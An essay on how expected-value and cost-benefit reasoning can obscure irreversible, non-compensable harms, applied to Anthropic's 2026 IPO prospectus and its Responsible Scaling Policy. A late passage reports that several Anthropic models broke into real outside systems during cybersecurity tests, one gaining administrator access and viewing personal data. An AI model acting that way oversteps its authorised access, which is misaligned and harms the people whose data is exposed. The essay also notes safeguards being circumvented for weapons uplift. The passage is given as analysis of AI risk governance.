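# How Expected-Value Reasoning Can Hide Irreversible Harms in AI Safety Decisions

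## What expected value measures and what it leaves out

Expected-value reasoning is a way to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker lists each option's possible outcomes, assigns each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected value, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest one. Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century. People who build, regulate or study artificial intelligence now reason in a similar way, sometimes with actual numbers and sometimes informally, when they ask whether a system's benefits justify some chance that it will kill people.

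Expected-value reasoning makes people count harms they would rather not think about, including very improbable ones. But depending on how they calculate it, a single total may not show that a harm is irreversible, that nothing can compensate for it, or that it falls on particular people.

Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of values. A utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for the decision, and it need not be proportional to money or deaths. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning €100, which has an expected value of €50. Someone can value the ticket at only €30 without making an arithmetic mistake, because for that person €100 has exactly twice the utility of €30. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice, though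 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite values, goods that share no common scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

Two methods derived from expected value matter for public decisions. The first is cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts put a money value on every outcome, including deaths, and usually weight uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. The second is the formula "risk equals probability times severity". If analysts measure severity in deaths, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths. According to Hansson, this use of the word "risk" entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one.

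### Four policies with one expected death each

Imagine a government choosing among four policies. Under the named-victim policy, one person whose name everyone knows is certain to die. Under the lottery, officials draw one name from a million, and that person dies. Under the scattered risk, each of a million people independently faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. Under the extinction gamble, there is a one-in-eight-billion chance that all eight billion people on Earth die, and otherwise nobody is harmed.

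Multiplying deaths by probability gives exactly one expected death for each policy, so anyone who judges by expected deaths alone has to be indifferent among them.

| Policy | Risk to each person exposed | Chance that nobody dies | Most deaths possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | Certain death | None | 1 |
| Lottery | 1 in a million | None | 1 |
| Scattered risk | 1 in a million | About 37% | 1 million |
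| Extinction gamble | 1 in 8 billion | All but 1 in 8 billion | 8 billion |

The named-victim policy and the lottery are certain to cause the same number of deaths, but they differ in how people share the danger before the draw. In *How to value a person's life* (2022), the philosopher John Broome considers 10,000 people who each run a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and accepts that under expected utility theory this is just as bad as one certain death. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that spreading the risk is fairer, and Broome thinks this is a good point. He would leave the sum of goods and harms alone and weigh fairness separately, so that people sometimes ought not to do what does the most good.

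The lottery and the scattered risk put each person in the same danger, but they produce different death tolls. The lottery always kills one. The scattered risk kills nobody about 37% of the time, one person about 37% of the time, and two or more in the remaining 26%. (The bad tail is mild here: the chance of ten or more deaths is roughly one in nine million.)

Keeney showed in 1980 that sharing risk fairly can conflict with avoiding large disasters. The variance of the death toll measures how widely the toll varies around its average. If people die independently, person *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, this variance is the sum of the *p*ᵢ minus the sum of their squares. With an expected toll of one, the variance is 1 − 1 = 0 if one person bears the whole risk and just under 1 if a million people share it equally. For a fixed expected toll, evening out the risks always shrinks the sum of squares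 and so increases the variance.

That argument assumes that deaths are independent. Real catastrophes tend to strike people together, so *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the argument to linked risks. The lottery and the extinction gamble both involve linked risks, since one person's death guarantees that everyone else lives in the lottery and that everyone else dies in the gamble. So a policy that treats everyone equally may never kill more than one person, or it may risk killing them all. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) proves a related conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding ambiguity about the total loss, without assuming independence.

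The extinction gamble gives each person the smallest risk of any of the gambles, 8,000 times smaller than in the lottery. It stands out only when we consider the whole population, because it could kill everyone.

Hansson writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that expected utility theory rules out a special aversion to such disasters if all deaths count equally and simply add up. Nobody may then prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death to a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty. That preference accepts twice as many expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005), as defenders of the plain sum rightly object. But counting deaths this way is a choice. Suppose a planner instead scores the badness of a disaster by the square of the number killed. The named-victim policy and the lottery still score 1, the scattered risk scores about 2, and the extinction gamble scores eight billion. Squaring is arbitrary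 and probably far too steep, but it shows that a probability-weighted sum can distinguish a scattered risk from an extinction gamble if badness rises faster than the number of deaths.

In a real dispute resembling the extinction gamble, a plain expected-value calculation exposed the harm. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered the hypothetical danger that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated an upper bound of two in a hundred million on the probability over ten years and described this as safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The head of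 a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent's comparison seems a fair test, though he noted that the figure was an upper limit and that the true risk may well have been zero.

Kent then argued that 120 understated what was at stake because it covered only people already alive and left out the rest of the biosphere and the record of human history. With a rough allowance for future generations over the billion years the Earth has left, the loss rose from about 10¹⁰ lives to about 10¹⁷. Multiplying probability by loss exposed a harm that "two in a hundred million" had concealed, but the result still depended on which losses were counted.

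### Losses that no one can undo or repay

Death is permanent under all four policies, so they do not differ in the sense of "irreversible" that means no later action can undo the harm. They do differ in a second sense, in which an act is irreversible if it closes off choices that would otherwise have stayed open. After a single death, the government can still repeal its policy, study what went wrong and choose differently, but after an extinction no one is left to do so.

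Both senses of irreversibility need a threshold of seriousness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act is irreversible in some way because time runs forward. An afternoon spent playing tennis can never be spent working, and a five-year delay in drilling for oil means five years without that oil. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for a special protective principle. When people speak of irreversible harm, they mean a serious harm that is made worse by being permanent.

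The sense of irreversibility that concerns closed choices comes from economics. A firm that sinks money into a factory it cannot resell has given up the chance to wait for better information. Keeping that chance can be worth paying for, and economists call its worth option value. Sunstein cautions that irreversible losses often lie on all sides. Cutting fossil fuel use may mean more nuclear power, which has permanent dangers of its own, and the money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either. He adds that people sometimes close off choices on purpose, as when a nation binds itself with a constitution. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to examine what an act closes off before adding it to a total, but it does not settle whether to do the act.

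Many irreversible losses are easy to compensate. Nobody can restore a burned banknote, but another note leaves its owner no worse off. A harm is non-compensable if no payment or other benefit can make the person who suffers it as well off as before, and death is the clearest case. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) starts from economists' definition of the cost of a loss as the smallest sum the loser would accept as full compensation. It argues that, leaving bequests aside, no finite sum could compensate someone for immediate death, because the dead cannot use money.

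This does not make life infinitely valuable, as Broome points out. If no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, that would show only that roses are a poor measure of the value of fine weather, not that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Money can measure larger values than roses can, but still not the value of a life. A project that will kill somebody might still be right, all things considered, if it spares millions of people great suffering, but its backers cannot truthfully claim that everyone is fully compensated.

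Economists found a way round this, which Broome traces to E. J. Mishan in 1969. In Broome's phrase, "death is commuted to risk of death". Most projects raise the risk of death for many people rather than killing anyone who can be named in advance, and people will accept a finite sum for a small extra risk. Analysts add up those sums and enter the total as the cost.

An identified victim is a particular person whom others know to be harmed or about to be harmed. A statistical victim is one of the people who will be harmed at some rate, without anyone knowing which people. Broome imagines that a computer has put the names of those a project will kill into a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone in the population accepts a modest sum and the project passes, but if it were opened, no payment could satisfy the people on the list. The same people die either way. The method can even rank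 a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. Mishan defended it by arguing that each person is the best judge of their own interest, so analysts must accept the price people put on a risk. Broome replies that people set this price in ignorance, and that the government already knows somebody will die, which is all that matters.

### The price of a small risk

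Governments nevertheless need some figure, and most use the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The agency adds that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after adjustment for prices and real incomes.

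The payment a person needs to accept a risk of death grows faster than the risk, so $14.2 million is not the price at which someone would agree to die. In a simple model, a person's welfare is proportional to wealth *w* while alive, and money is worth nothing to them after death. The smallest payment *c* that would persuade this person to accept a risk of death *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)(*w* + *c*) = *w*, which gives *c* = *wp*/(1 − *p*). If *w* is $10 million, the person needs about $100 to accept a risk of 1 in 100,000, as in the EPA's example, but $10 million for a risk of one half and $990 million for a risk of 99%. No payment is enough if death is certain. If extra money brings less and less satisfaction, up to some ceiling, no payment is enough even at some risks below certainty. Broome explains that compensation has to grow faster than the risk because the likelier people are to die,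 the less good the money will do them.

Putting a price on a life is still useful, and refusing to do so can do more harm. Hansson recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that in 1950 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended a strategy to the US Air Force that would have killed more aircrew than the Air Force would accept. RAND had left the crews' deaths out of its calculations, which had the same effect as pricing their lives at zero. Using an explicit price consistently also helps an agency with a fixed budget save as many people as it can. The problem arises when someone treats the rate at which people exchange money for small risks as payment for a death.

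Much cost-benefit analysis rests on a test that makes that slide easy. Under this test, which Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 and John Hicks supported, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. The EPA says its own benefit-cost test checks whether such compensation is possible in principle, and warns that the test does not account for who gains and who loses. As Broome recounts, Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the usual way of applying the test, adding up people's compensation sums, could rank A above B and also B above A. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, objects that the EPA was still relying on the test in 2023, some 70 years after its critics had discredited it.

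Deaths raise a more basic problem, because the imagined compensation is impossible when the loser is dead. A factory that ruined a neighbor's crops could at least have paid to replace them, even if it never did. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* rejects the standard reply that only the risk of death, not the death itself, needs to be compensable. One can reject the Kaldor-Hicks test and still think that a policy with fatal side effects is worth having, but its supporters must then argue explicitly that some people's gains outweigh other people's deaths.

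### From a death to a line in the accounts

When an organization makes a decision that could kill people, it usually converts the harm into a final figure in three steps. An analyst scores the harm to a person in dollars, deaths or points on a severity scale, then multiplies the score by a probability. The result goes into the organization's own accounts, alongside its revenue and other costs.

Scoring can hide whether money could compensate for a loss, since all losses appear in the same unit. It can also hide whether a loss is permanent. A five-point severity scale may give its top score both to a single death and to human extinction. A harm that nobody listed counts as zero, as the loss of aircrews did in RAND's analysis.

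Expected value multiplies probability by harm to give a single number, so a reader who sees "one expected death" can't tell whether it means one certain death or a one-in-eight-billion chance of eight billion deaths. The number also leaves out who bears the risk, whether people would die separately or together, and whether anyone would be left to correct the mistake.

When a company enters an expected loss in its accounts, it records organizational risk, which is what the company itself may lose through lawsuits, regulation, damaged reputation or missed sales. The victim's loss is included only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it. Suppose a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion kills a named person, and a court awards damages equal to the Transportation Department's figure. The company records a loss of $14.2 million. If the same company takes the extinction gamble, which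 also amounts to one expected death, its expected loss is $125. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the calculation is $1 trillion divided by eight billion.

A probability-weighted sum can value deaths nonlinearly, use a unit other than money, and include losses to people outside the company. An analyst can also report the distribution of possible death tolls beside the average, mark which losses are permanent, and list the people at risk separately from the shareholders. Defenders of expected utility argue that a good enough utility function can encode any of these concerns. Hansson agrees that outcomes can be defined broadly enough to include violated rights and bad intentions, but argues that the wrong of taking a risk with someone else's life is not a feature of any outcome. For example, a person who drops a brick from a high building without looking has done something wrong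 even if it hits nobody.

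## Anthropic's share prospectus: human extinction as a business risk

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, filed a form called an S-1 with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The form contains a prospectus, which must list "risk factors" that could make the investment lose value. The list is therefore about risks to the company, and Anthropic included threats to the survival of humanity along with staff turnover and the cost of computing power.

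Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long, at 69,800 words against 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The gravest warning is one sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces in full. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. That is a fair description of this sentence, in which Anthropic reports the concerns without saying whether it shares them or how likely it thinks the outcome is.

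### How harm to people becomes harm to the business

One risk is that someone uses Claude to make a weapon. Anthropic states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons, and concedes that people have already got around its safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns that a severe incident could affect customers and the public while exposing the company to liability, regulatory costs and damage to customer trust. Deaths from an attack with such a weapon would not in themselves be a loss to shareholders. They would affect the company's finances through lawsuits, new rules and canceled contracts, none of which would necessarily be ten times as large if the attack killed ten times as many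 people.

Anthropic also lists the risk that its models may improve faster than it can put safety measures in place. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying this would increase the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", any of which could adversely affect the business. A "safety incident" could mean anything from a leaked password to a massacre, but the stated consequence is the same possible harm to the business.

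Anthropic also warns that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human involvement. It adds that even if its own models do no such harm, a serious incident at another developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. So a company's organizational risk can include harm caused by others, and it can leave out harm the company caused itself if nobody traces it back.

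The prospectus also lists precautions as risks. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show a need for more work, and that it warns this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. For a shareholder, a catastrophe and the delay that might prevent it could both lower the share price. The prospectus treats frankness as a risk as well. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

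### Two estimates from inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in a 2023 interview. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, including through misuse or war, at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes that range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's estimate covered more than extinction.

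Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. The post, quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was a reply to a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. The State of AI reported that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

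These are personal judgments, not the output of a model, and they concern AI in general rather than Anthropic's products. The following arithmetic nevertheless treats the whole risk as if it belonged to one company. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or about $1 trillion, in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). A 10% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, or $125 per expected death, the same as in the extinction gamble.

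An investor has no reason to subtract even $100 billion from the value of the shares. Somebody choosing between Anthropic stock and a savings account loses both if everyone dies, so the possibility of extinction gives them no financial reason to choose the savings account. A catastrophe that ruined Anthropic but spared the banks would give them one. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). We can infer very little from this about how likely those investors thought extinction was.

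### Why the expected loss stops growing

Extinction is an extreme case of a problem that arises with much smaller disasters. Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay a court judgment against them. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects safety in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company with assets worth *W* could cause a harm *H* with probability *p*. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the law makes the company pay for all the harm it does, the company's expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*, because it cannot pay more than it has.

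If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a harm, its shareholders' expected loss equals the total expected loss until the harm reaches $1 trillion. Above that, the shareholders' expected loss stays at $10 billion while the total keeps rising.

| Harm if the accident happens | Society's expected loss | Company's expected loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
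| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| $200 trillion | $2 trillion | $10 billion |

This changes which precautions are worth buying for the company. Suppose it could spend $6 billion to halve the probability of the $20 trillion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall by $100 billion but the company's would fall by only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about its own money would refuse. Such a company would also have no financial reason to shrink an accident that would bankrupt it either way. If a precaution left the probability at 1% but cut the damage from $20 trillion to $2 trillion, society's expected loss would fall by $180 billion and the company's would not change.

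The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company that took due care pays nothing. If a court would count the $6 billion precaution as due care, the company would gain by buying it, because doing so would remove its entire $10 billion of expected liability. It would still refuse an equally effective precaution costing $12 billion. A negligence rule also helps only if courts can determine what due care means for a technology that changes every few months.

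The $10 billion in the table is an upper limit. A company's market value is mostly a forecast of future profits, which would vanish after a catastrophe, so victims could not collect a trillion dollars from a company that was worth a trillion the day before. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed about $800 billion to computing power. If victims could collect only the $131 billion, a 1% risk would cost the company $1.3 billion in expectation. In a bankruptcy, they would have to share the $131 billion with the computing suppliers.

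If everyone dies, the company's expected liability falls to zero, because nobody is left to sue it or to hear the case. Liability law makes people careful by threatening to make them pay for harm afterward, so it only works if someone is left to bring a claim.

Insurance is the usual remedy when a company could do more damage than it can pay for. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge for the risk and could demand precautions. But such a company has little reason to buy full cover. In the example, a fair premium for the $20 trillion accident would be $200 billion, but it would spare the company an expected loss of only $10 billion. Most of the premium would pay for harm that the company could otherwise leave uncompensated.

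Anthropic says its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover such an incident.

Insurers have been unable to fully cover far smaller disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the insurance economist Robert Hartwig told Congress that an offshore driller could typically buy about $1 billion of liability cover, and that the industry "simply cannot provide $10 billion". ProgramBusiness' *Hartwig Speaks to Congressional Panel Says Insurers Unable to Provide $10B* gives some of his reasons: the world market for energy insurance collected no more than $3 billion a year in premiums,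 and insurers find it very hard to price extremely unlikely, extremely severe events. The spill eventually cost BP, the oil company responsible, about $65 billion, which it was able to pay.

*Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* examines how American property and liability insurers would cope with a catastrophe of around $100 billion. In theory, they can pay the most if each insurer's losses rise and fall exactly with the whole industry's, because then none fails while others have money to spare. The $20 trillion accident is about 200 times as large as that catastrophe.

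### Risk to whom?

Professional definitions of risk differ on whether harm to outsiders counts in its own right. ISO 31000, the risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organization managing the risk, and the standard lets the organization choose them. If a company's objectives include not killing anyone, a possible death is a risk even if it would cost the company nothing. If its only objective is profit, the death is a risk only to the extent that it would reduce profit.

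The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, focus on the people who might be harmed. Under the principles, companies should judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (how far anyone could restore the victims to a position at least as good as before). A company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable. The principles let companies do this within their ordinary risk management, provided they look beyond risks to the company itself. Irremediability here covers both irreversible and non-compensable harm.

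Under these principles, extinction would go at the top of Anthropic's list, and even a ruinously expensive contract dispute would go near the bottom, because money can remedy it. The official commentary also says that a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights elsewhere in its operations.

The weakness of this approach is its treatment of probability. According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, a low probability does not offset a high severity. This rule stops a company from multiplying a grave harm by a small probability and then ignoring it. But applied without limit, it would prioritize a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction over a fatal accident that will probably happen next week. The principles also give little guidance on whether to run a small risk of a terrible harm for a large benefit to other people, which is the decision an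 AI developer says it faces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) falls between the two. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 adapts some of its wording from ISO 31000 and describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Unlike ISO 31000, it specifies that harm can fall on individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet, and it lists damage to a company's reputation as one of many harms.

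NIST does not tell companies how much risk to tolerate, but its framework sets one limit that applies however the expected harms and benefits add up. If severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", developers should safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risk sufficiently. A company using the framework would still have to decide for itself when a catastrophic risk is "present".

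### The Ford Pinto memo

People who accuse a company of putting a price on its customers' deaths usually mention the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Mark Dowie's 1977 *Mother Jones* article *Pinto Madness* made a 1973 Ford memo famous. In the version most people remember, Ford calculated that paying off burned customers would be cheaper than making an $11 repair to each car, so it decided not to make the repair.

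The memo did compare deaths with the price of a repair. It estimated that preventing certain fuel leaks would avoid 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 burned vehicles. It valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. The repair would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, nearly three times the estimated benefit.

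The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal regulator that was considering a new safety standard. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it covered cars and light trucks across the industry rather than Pintos. The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a traffic death costs society, not from a forecast of what Ford would pay in court. The memo could not have guided the Pinto's design, because the car had already gone on sale in 1970. Schwartz still accepted that Ford had passed up safer fuel tank designs partly to save money.

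So the memo was a social cost-benefit analysis. It had the faults of that method, and it put a very low value on a death by today's standards because it counted mostly lost earnings. At the Transportation Department's current value of a statistical life, the 180 deaths alone would come to about $2.6 billion, against repair costs of roughly $1 billion in today's money, so the benefits of the repair would easily exceed its cost. But the memo's total included every burned person, whoever ended up paying. In the legend, Ford counted only what deaths would cost the company. A prospectus counts deaths that way in its list of risk factors, so it includes less of the harm than the real memo did.

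Ford's analysts were making a recommendation, whereas Anthropic's lawyers were describing an investment. The S-1 does not compare a number of deaths with the cost of preventing them.

### What a prospectus is for

The form of these warnings comes from US securities rules, which require a company to disclose the material factors that make its shares risky and to explain how each one affects the company or the shares. A risk factor that described a pandemic without mentioning the business would not comply. Lawyers also have good reason to list everything, since shareholders may sue over a danger that the company left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The S-1's move from deaths to lost revenue is therefore weak evidence about how anyone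 at Anthropic thinks.

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, agrees that the prospectus serves its purpose but objects that no equivalent document exists for people other than investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti proposes adding a "Public Risk Statement" about how AI harms third parties. He has helped compile a register of 103 AI risks, which he uses to look for gaps in the prospectus. The register includes the cases of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

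None of these three was obviously harmed by Anthropic. The Kenyan worker, for example, helped make OpenAI's ChatGPT. Still, they are particular people who have already been harmed, and a list of future threats to one company's revenue would not include them. Chakravorti found one passing mention of overreliance on AI in the prospectus and no mention of the loss of skills.

Anthropic also uses a separate safety policy, not the prospectus's risk factors, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it publishes risk reports about those decisions. It could, in principle, give full weight to every life when it decides on a release and still write exactly this S-1. The judgment-proof calculation also leaves out the executives' own motive to avoid extinction, which would kill them and their families. That motive is real but limited, because people sometimes accept large risks to themselves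 for wealth, glory or a cause. The other eight billion people would bear the risk without having chosen it.

Liability does make companies pay for some of the harm they do. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The settlement pays authors and publishers roughly $3,000 a book for about half a million books that Anthropic had copied from pirate libraries. Liability suited this harm because the victims were identifiable, money could largely compensate them, and the company could afford to pay. Courts can also make a company pay more than the value of the harm it did. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Pinto at the age of 13. The judge cut the award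 to $3.5 million, but the jury's figure for one boy was close to the $137 million that the memo gave as the cost of repairing 12.5 million vehicles.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts use punitive damages against AI developers. If a company causes a modest accident that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would charge it for the catastrophe it risked as well as the damage it did, while it can still pay. Anthropic's filing may contain such a case. Mills reports that four of the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that in one incident a model gained administrator access and viewed an individual's personal information. Ordinary damages for that would be small. To set punitive damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the incident was to turn into something far worse and multiply that probability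 by the estimated harm.

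## Anthropic's scaling policy: from fixed safety limits to weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic decides what to train and release under a voluntary safety policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Unlike the S-1, the policy commits Anthropic to weighing costs and benefits "from the perspective of the world at large", so a death counts whether or not anyone could sue over it.

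A scaling policy is a set of if-then commitments. The developer picks a dangerous ability that a future model might have and decides in advance which safeguards such a model would need. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers those safeguards. Staff test new models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the developer must have the safeguards in place before going ahead. Deciding early is attractive because the developer doesn't yet have a finished model to sell or a rival about to release a better one.

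Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed this threshold needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy. If Anthropic's testers could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, the company had to treat it as having crossed it.

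### A limit that benefits could not raise

Under version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The company had weighed the benefits of frontier AI against its risks when it designed these standards, but once a model crossed a threshold, no potential benefit could excuse a missing safeguard. Similarly, officials weigh faster travel against deaths when they set a speed limit, but drivers may not exceed it even when a trip is unusually valuable.

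Anthropic's limit was less strict than a speed limit, though. The company never put a number on "acceptable", and it left the safeguards for the most advanced models largely undefined. It could also rewrite the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions expressly allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers were not adhering to similar ones. He concedes that outsiders could easily have seen the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirms that they had some reason to, since the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

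Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised the text four times since. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in its December 2 update to the policy page.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for going ahead with a dangerous model | Safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels | Anthropic explains why the benefits justify the risks |
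| If the safeguards fall short | Cut the risk to acceptable levels or hold the model back | Report the gap; delay is compulsory only in certain competitive situations |
| Other developers' behavior | Does not change the required safeguards | Can change what Anthropic must do |
| Benefits | Weighed once, when designing the standards | Weighed in every risk report |

### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed limit

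When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy, it explained that thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from them is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

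Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards future models would need looked impossible for one company to build. RAND has described the highest level of security for model weights, which would stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have complied by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the point of having a policy.

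The new policy contains two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains more demanding measures that the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

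Fixed limits still apply in two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it can do so or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their precautions or wait. Both situations depend on what rival companies have built in private, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

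In any other situation, the main requirement is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must include a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. There is a good case for weighing benefits, because a limit that ignores them will sometimes block a model that would have saved far more people than it endangered. But Anthropic can now also accept a risk that was too large under version 2.2 if it judges the benefits to be large enough.

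### Sabotage that nobody notices

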